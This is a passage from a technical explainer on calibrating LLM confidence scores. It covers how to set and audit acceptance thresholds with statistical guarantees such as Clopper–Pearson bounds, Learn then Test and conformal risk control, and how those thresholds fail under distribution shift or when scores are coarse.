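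| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +0.301 | +0.832 |

All four agents became more overconfident as their runs went on, although the late figure for Gemini comes from only 13 steps. This is probably because successful runs tend to finish early, leaving mostly failures near the limit, and the agents' confidence doesn't fall enough to reflect this.

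A single ECE over all steps hides the pattern, just as a combined ECE hid the difference between English and Swahili. For Qwen2.5-32B, recalibrating all the steps together reduced the combined ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

In ALFWorld, the step number alone predicted success better than the agents' own confidence. For Qwen3.5-9B's runs, the step number had an AUROC of 0.755, compared with 0.533 for the agent's confidence. Llama's confidence had an AUROC of 0.293, so it tended to be higher in runs that failed. Recalibration cut Llama's ECE from 0.650 to less than 0.001, but only by giving nearly every step the same score. Those scores would pass even a strict ECE threshold, but a monitor couldn't use them to decide which runs to stop. On HotpotQA, Gemini's confidence ranked runs better than the step number, so an operator has to test whether confidence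 is the better predictor for each agent and task.

In long search tasks, a model's confidence may become useful only at the end. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested five open models on research tasks that required many web searches. Stated confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85. None of the signals they tested exceeded 0.60 halfway through a run, and all were still below 0.70 at the 90 percent point. The agents often switched to a different line of search, so their early confidence referred to one they later abandoned. On one benchmark, 87 percent of runs contained such a switch.

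Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and using its final confidence to decide whether to start again. This suits research tasks, where a failed attempt mostly wastes computing time, but it does not protect users when an early action sends a payment or deletes a file.

An agent's confidence can have a high final AUROC without being an accurate probability of success. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that stated confidence exceeded the success rate with all three methods it tested. It recommends using the scores to rank cases unless the operator recalibrates them.

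Recalibrating an agent takes more runs than you might expect from the number of steps, because all the steps in a run share the same final outcome. For example, 100 runs of 50 steps provide 100 outcomes, not 5,000. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) notes that margins of error based on individual steps therefore understate the uncertainty. Resampling whole runs avoids this mistake. If an agent attempts the same task several times, all of its attempts at that task should be resampled together.

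## Setting and checking a threshold from observed errors

An operator can measure the error rate above a confidence threshold directly, without ECE. This takes labelled cases, meaning cases from the intended use whose answers someone has marked right or wrong. The procedure is:

1. Fix the highest acceptable selective risk, which is the error rate among accepted cases.
2. Draw labelled cases at random from the intended use and split them at random into two parts.
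3. Choose a threshold using one part.
4. Apply it to the other part, count the accepted cases and the errors among them, and calculate an upper bound on the error rate.
5. Use the threshold only if the bound is within the limit, and report its coverage along with the bound.

Suppose the billing company wants at most 1 percent of its unreviewed answers to be wrong, and has 2,000 labelled questions from its own customers. It uses 500 of them to choose a threshold of 0.97. Of the answers to the other 1,500, 300 meet this threshold. If all 300 are right, the company can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is at most 1 percent. If one is wrong, the upper bound is about 1.6 percent and the threshold fails the check, even though only 0.3 percent of the accepted answers were wrong.

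Before collecting data, the operator can check whether the limit is realistic. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives the smallest share of cases that a system must refer. If a system gets a share $\mu$ of all answers wrong and the limit is $\alpha$, that share is

$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha},$$

even if confidence ranks every right answer above every wrong one. A model that is 80 percent accurate has to refer at least 19 percent of its cases to meet a limit of 1 percent. Real confidence scores rank less well, so the actual share will be higher.

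For some tasks, no threshold works. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) had models read a political claim and predict which of six ratings a fact-checker had given it. Jev, the commercial labelling model from earlier sections, was right on only 45 percent of its 20 most confident answers. None of the threshold rules accepted any claims, even with an error limit of 10 percent. Merging the six ratings into two made the task easier, and 95 to 97 percent of the models' 100 most confident answers were then right.

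### How many labelled cases the bound needs

If the true error rate is $u$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent accepted cases is $(1-u)^n$. For $u = 0.01$ and $n = 299$ this is just under 5 percent, so 299 accepted cases without an error are enough to show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is at most 1 percent. A limit of 0.1 percent takes 2,995. (Brom and Weigang get 298 for the 1 percent limit because they use a Bayesian method whose prior counts as one extra right answer.)

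If there are $k$ errors, the upper bound is the value of $u$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}u^j(1-u)^{n-j} = 0.05.$$

Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound. At the bound, $k$ or fewer errors would occur only 5 percent of the time.

These counts include only accepted cases, so the operator has to collect more cases when coverage is low. At 20 percent coverage, the operator needs a random sample of about 1,495 cases to get 299 accepted ones, and about 14,975 for the 0.1 percent limit. The bound uses only the labels of accepted cases, so the operator can run the system on all 1,495 and have people check only the 299 or so above the threshold.

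Requiring zero errors also rejects many good systems. The next table shows how many accepted cases the operator needs for a 1 percent limit if they allow a few errors, and how often a system with a true error rate of 0.2 percent would pass.

| Errors allowed | Accepted cases | Total cases at 20% coverage | Chance that the 0.2% system passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 1,495 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 2,365 | 76% |
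| 2 | 628 | 3,140 | 87% |
| 3 | 773 | 3,865 | 93% |

The operator has to choose a row before seeing the results. Stopping at 299 cases if there are no errors, and otherwise continuing to 473, would give a bad system two chances to pass.

### Why trying many thresholds breaks the guarantee

The 95 percent confidence applies to a single threshold that the operator fixed before looking at the test data. Suppose an operator tests 20 thresholds that are all slightly too risky, each with a 5 percent chance of passing. If the tests were independent, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one threshold passed. Tests on the same data share many cases, so the real chance is lower but can still be well above 5 percent.

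A common shortcut is to pick the lowest threshold at which the observed error rate is within the limit. This favours thresholds that produced few errors on the labelled cases by chance. With 500 accepted answers and a true accuracy of 99 percent, the observed accuracy has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, so chance can easily determine which threshold is picked.

Brom and Weigang measured how often the shortcut fails. For each of 190 combinations of model, data and target accuracy, they drew thousands of calibration samples, chose a threshold on each, and checked its accuracy on a fixed reference set. The models were Jev and versions of Laya, an open labelling model. In 147 of the 190 combinations, the shortcut missed the target in clearly more than 5 percent of the samples. A method called Learn then Test did so in none. These are the averages:

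| Model | Target missed, shortcut | Target missed, Learn then Test | Accepted per 1,000, shortcut | Accepted per 1,000, Learn then Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 29.0% | 1.2% | 659 | 478 |
| Laya as released | 47.7% | 1.0% | 277 | 89 |
| Laya after fine-tuning | 32.1% | 1.7% | 737 | 652 |

A weak model can accept far fewer cases with the guarantee than with the shortcut. For Laya as released, the number was only about a third as large.

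*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes two ways to keep the guarantee. One is to choose the threshold and then test it on separate data, as in the procedure above. The other, the Bonferroni correction, is to test $K$ thresholds on the same data but allow each only a $0.05/K$ chance of wrongly passing. With 20 thresholds, meeting a 1 percent error limit then requires 597 accepted cases without an error instead of 299. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) also uses this correction, and its method returns no threshold if none qualifies.

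### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. For each threshold, the hypothesis is that selective risk is above the limit. The p-value is the chance of seeing this few errors or fewer if selective risk were exactly at the limit, and a threshold passes if its p-value is at most 0.05. The operator can use the Bonferroni correction, but testing the thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stopping at the first failure usually allows more cases to be accepted.

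Here is a hypothetical example with 2,000 labelled cases and a limit of 1 percent:

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 0 | 0.018 | passes |
| 0.97 | 700 | 2 | 0.029 | passes |
| 0.95 | 900 | 5 | 0.114 | fails, so testing stops |
| 0.90 | 1,300 | 6 | 0.025 | not tested |

The operator uses a threshold of 0.97, with 35 percent coverage. With the Bonferroni correction, each p-value would have to be at most 0.0125, and no threshold would pass.

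Testing in a fixed order needs no correction because a threshold that is too risky can pass only if the first such threshold in the order passes, and that happens at most 5 percent of the time. The guarantee would not hold if an operator noticed the result at 0.90 and used that threshold after all. Brom and Weigang tested a rule that does this by keeping the lowest threshold that qualifies anywhere in the order. In 128 of the 190 combinations, the rule accepted more cases on average than Learn then Test, but it has no guarantee, and in one combination its failure rate was clearly above 5 percent.

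Learn then Test does not require calibrated confidence. The p-values depend only on which cases each threshold accepts, so any score that ranks answers reasonably well works. It requires that the labelled cases are independent draws from the population the system will face, and that the operator chose the thresholds and their order without looking at those cases. Many people use the observed scores as candidate thresholds, which makes the guarantee approximate.

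The guarantee also covers only one planned analysis. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) points out that certificates for several configurations give no joint guarantee. A team that tests five prompts this way and releases the one with the best coverage makes the same mistake as an operator who tries many thresholds.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a related method with a weaker guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, show how to keep the average loss within a limit, as long as the loss never rises when the threshold becomes stricter. The share of all cases that are both accepted and wrong meets this condition. If $k$ of $n$ labelled cases are accepted and wrong, the method uses the lowest threshold for which

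$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

With 1,999 labelled cases and a limit of 1 percent, this allows 19 accepted errors. But at 20 percent coverage, only about 400 cases are accepted, so nearly 5 percent of those could be wrong.

Selective risk doesn't meet the condition, because a stricter threshold can remove more right answers than wrong ones. In the five-answer example from the section on discrimination, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 increased selective risk from 0.25 to 0.33. The 2022 paper proves that for losses that can rise like this, the method's average loss can be arbitrarily close to the maximum.

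*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that a guarantee is still possible if the procedure is stable, meaning that adding one more case to the data would hardly change the loss. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to selective risk in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*. They first give a counterexample showing that an earlier method, which used the loosest threshold that looked safe on the calibration data, could exceed the limit even when the cases were independent draws from one population.

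Their own method starts from a strict threshold already known to be safe and uses the calibration data to loosen it. The gain can be small. Suppose the limit is 5 percent, and with 1,000 calibration cases, the strict threshold accepts 40 percent of cases with a 2 percent error rate. By their formula, the new threshold can accept at most ten more of the calibration cases.

All these conformal guarantees hold on average over many possible calibration sets. Hullman and colleagues warn that people sometimes misread such guarantees as applying to an individual case. An operator has only one calibration set, and the threshold chosen from it may allow an error rate above the limit. Learn then Test is usually a better choice for an operator with a firm limit, because it controls the probability of choosing such a threshold.

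### Scores with only a few values

All of these methods can only use the thresholds that the model's confidence scores allow. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) studied 25 combinations of model and dataset, all with yes-or-no answers. They counted between 1 and 13 levels of stated confidence at which an operator could set a threshold, with a median of 6. In the median combination, 58 percent of the test cases had the same stated confidence.

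Suppose a model gives 20 percent of its answers a confidence of 1.0, and 0.5 percent of those are wrong. It gives another 60 percent a confidence of 0.95, and 3 percent of those are wrong. The selective risk is 0.5 percent at a threshold of 1.0 and about 2.4 percent at a threshold of 0.95. If the limit is 1 percent, the operator must use the threshold of 1.0, which gives only 20 percent coverage, although many of the answers at 0.95 may be just as safe.

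Recalibration can't add levels, and asking for more decimals doesn't help either. When Sun and colleagues asked for three decimal places, the scores separated the two classes less well in all six combinations they tested. Asking ten questions about each case and combining the answers with a trained classifier raised the median number of levels to 228. But this takes ten model calls per case, and it tended to make the risk-coverage curve worse for strong models. Token probabilities offer more levels with a single call, but they weren't available for seven of the nine models.

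Rounding can also prevent an operator from setting a stricter threshold. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and in Brom and Weigang's test in Portuguese, 728 of 1,000 answers had a probability of 1.00. Four of those were wrong, an error rate of 0.55 percent. A system with a true error rate of 1 percent would do at least this well about 15 percent of the time, so the result doesn't establish that the true rate is below 1 percent. The threshold is already at its maximum, so the operator can only collect more data.

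### Errors by the system and its reviewers

A threshold divides the work between the system and its reviewers, and both make mistakes. If coverage is $\kappa$, selective risk is $r$, and reviewers get a share $h$ of the referred cases wrong, then

$$\text{total error} = \kappa r + (1-\kappa)h.$$

If coverage is 20 percent, selective risk is 1 percent and the reviewer error rate is 4 percent, total error is 0.2 + 3.2 = 3.4 percent, almost all of it from the reviewers. If a lower threshold raises coverage to 60 percent and selective risk to 2 percent, total error falls to 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8 percent, even though the system's own error rate has doubled.

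This assumes that the reviewers' error rate is the same whichever cases they get. A lower threshold leaves them with the hardest cases, and if their error rate on those is 6 percent, total error rises to 3.6 percent. An operator therefore needs to measure the reviewers' error rate on referred cases, not on a random sample of all cases. A limit on selective risk can still make sense if the system's mistakes are more harmful or harder to correct than the reviewers'.

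### When conditions change

All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the labelled ones, and small differences can break them. When Brom and Weigang tested their thresholds on new items from the same dataset, a fine-tuned version of Laya was 96.5 percent accurate instead of 97.5 percent. The Learn then Test threshold was meant to ensure 99 percent accuracy among accepted answers, but on the new items it missed that target in 30 percent of the calibration samples.

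They also set a threshold for Jev in English, aiming for 95 percent accuracy, and applied it to the same questions in 51 other languages and regional variants. The threshold achieved that accuracy in only 8 of them. Jev's ECE was low in all 51, between 0.009 and 0.030, so it did not reveal the failures.

The threshold failed because it had little room for error. In English it accepted more than 99 percent of the answers, and 96.2 percent of those were right, only 1.2 points above the target. It failed wherever Jev's accuracy was at least 1.2 points lower than in English. Ordinary typing errors also lowered Jev's accuracy, by 0.7 to 2.2 points on average, and a threshold set on clean text then failed in 9 of 12 tests.

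An operator can guard against this by collecting labelled cases for each language or type of input, or by aiming for a stricter limit than necessary. If only the mix of questions has changed, and the operator knows how it has changed, weighting the labelled cases to match the new mix can restore the guarantee of conformal risk control. Weighting doesn't help if the system has become less accurate on the same kinds of questions.

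When the distribution of cases changes in an unknown way, *Conformal Risk Control* gives only a very loose bound on average loss. The bound grows by the sum of the differences between each calibration case's distribution and the new case's. With 1,000 calibration cases, a difference of 0.0001 for each raises the bound by 0.1.

### Monitoring after release

After release, the operator needs to keep checking a random sample of accepted answers. Reviewers already see the referred cases, but those have low confidence and are a poor guide to the error rate among accepted answers. If staff audit 5 percent of accepted answers, they need 5,980 accepted answers to reach the 299 audits required to confirm a limit of 1 percent again, which would take six days for a system that accepts 1,000 answers a day.

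Repeated tests also give a bad threshold more chances to pass. If selective risk stayed just above the limit all year, the threshold would have about a 46 percent chance of passing at least one of 12 monthly tests. Having 95 percent confidence over the whole year requires 546 audited answers without an error each month, instead of 299.

Brom and Weigang compared ways of responding to change in streams of 9,000 questions, with a target of 95 percent accuracy among accepted answers. New topics appeared partway through some streams, and pairs of labels swapped meanings in others. The table shows how often accuracy among accepted answers was below the target after the change, measured in windows of 500 questions.

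| Response | New topics | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| No response | 94% | 96% |
| Retrain when audits indicate a problem | 86% | 93% |
| Retrain every 3,000 questions | 83% | 62% |
| Choose the threshold again in every window | 37% | 21% |

Choosing the threshold again with Learn then Test worked best, but it still often missed the target. It also required people to label 302 and 572 of every 1,000 questions in the two streams, compared with 110 and 133 for retraining in response to audits. But retraining relied on only about 25 audits per window, too few to detect a problem quickly. In half of the streams with new topics, the first retraining came more than 1,900 questions after the change.

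The operator should also test again after any deliberate change to the system. The guarantee in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge* covers the complete pipeline as it was frozen before calibration. For a chatbot, this would include the model version, the prompt, the documents it can search and the method used to extract confidence.

### ECE as a pass mark

Luo and colleagues argue that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for choosing which answers to accept. Their argument applies to a single requirement such as an ECE below 0.05, which an evaluator might prefer because it is simple and uses every answer in the test. Two hypothetical systems illustrate the argument. Both handle 10,000 cases and act on answers with a confidence of at least 0.95.

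| | System D | System E |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted cases | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Confidence and accuracy, accepted | 0.99 and 0.90 | 0.99 and 0.992 |
| Confidence and accuracy, referred | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.50 and 0.65 |
| ECE | 0.009 | 0.091 |
| Selective risk | 10% | 0.8% |

System D passes easily, although one in ten of its accepted answers is wrong. System E fails because it is underconfident about cases that go to staff anyway.

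A developer can also lower ECE without making the system safer, either by giving every answer a confidence equal to the system's overall accuracy, as with System A in the first section, or by choosing easier test cases. For example, if a system is calibrated on easy questions and overconfident by 0.20 on hard ones, its ECE is 0.10 when half of the test questions are hard, but 0.04 when only a fifth are.

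The choice of bins offers a third way. *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) warns that this choice is fairly arbitrary and lets an analyst distort the results, on purpose or by accident. They consider this a particular problem for regulators who want one standard for everyone. Even if nobody manipulates the bins, a perfectly calibrated system can fail a test of 200 answers, as an earlier section showed.

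Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues recommend a measure without bins, which a regulator could specify exactly. One version is the same calculation as the cutoff error described earlier. For a perfectly calibrated system, its expected value on a large test is about

$$1.6 \times \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i c_i(1-c_i)}}{N},$$

so an evaluator can tell whether a result is larger than chance would produce. But a rule that passed every system without statistically significant miscalibration would reward small tests, which detect very little. System D would also still get a low value of 0.009.

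An evaluator that sets a pass mark for ECE should fix the bins and test cases itself and require a minimum test size. It should also set a separate limit on selective risk at the threshold the operator will use, since this limit provides most of the protection for users.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want calibration scores reported next to the main result on every benchmark and leaderboard, and want reviewers to treat their absence as a gap in the method. They propose disclosure but set no passing score. TypeSafe, the company that sells Jev, states in its documentation that outcomes with a probability of 1.0 "should occur 100% of the time", but adds that this describes groups of predictions and doesn't guarantee any single answer. Brom and Weigang found four errors in 728 answers, which contradicts a literal reading of that statement. The errors are still compatible with good calibration,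 because Jev rounds anything from 0.995 upwards to 1.00.

### Why ECE is still worth measuring

ECE is more useful for finding faults than for approving a system. It uses every answer, so it can reveal widespread overconfidence even when a test has too few accepted cases to bound selective risk. A reliability diagram then shows which confidence levels are affected, and net overconfidence shows whether the system is overconfident or underconfident overall. If ECE rises between two tests with the same questions and bins by more than chance would explain, the system has probably changed.

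Calibration also matters to an operator who calculates a threshold from costs. Brom and Weigang set the cost of a wrong answer at ten times that of a review, which gives a threshold of 0.9. For a poorly calibrated version of Laya, temperature scaling reduced the average cost per question from 0.99 reviews to 0.79. Jev was already well calibrated, and its cost at 0.9 was 0.248 reviews, close to the 0.234 it reached with a threshold fitted to labelled data.

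When a wrong answer cost 100 times as much as a review, the calculated threshold could work better than the fitted one. For a fine-tuned version of Laya, the average cost per question was 0.59 with the calculated threshold and 0.90 with the fitted threshold, because the fitted threshold depended on only a handful of errors in the labelled data. An operator with few labelled cases may therefore do better with calibrated scores and a calculated threshold at first, auditing accepted answers until enough have been checked to bound their error rate.
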